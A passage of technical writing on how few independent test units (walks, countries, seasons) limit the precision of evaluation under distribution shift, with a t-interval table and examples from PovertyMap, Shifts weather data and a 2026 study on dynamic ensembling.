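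The two walks supplied 60,709 sensor readings, but readings from the same walk share a phone position, pace and day. The 299 training runs don't add the variation in these conditions that a third walk could.

The same arithmetic applies to countries, seasons and ships. A 95% interval for an average over n independent test units extends t·s/√n on either side of the average, where s is the standard deviation between units and t comes from Student's distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in s.

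| Independent test units | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width of the interval, in multiples of s | 9.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

PovertyMap tests wealth models on five countries. If the coverage of the models' prediction intervals varied between countries with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average coverage over the five would be uncertain by about 10 points either way. More images from the same countries would hardly reduce that uncertainty.

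Zhou and Lin (2026), in *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, use a small labelled sample from the new setting to estimate whether combining several models with different weights in each of eight groups of similar inputs would beat using one set of weights for all. If fewer than two groups contain at least five labelled rows, they report that the gain cannot be estimated, instead of reporting zero. The effect of a different year in the Shifts weather data also cannot be estimated, because one summer is not enough to calculate s.
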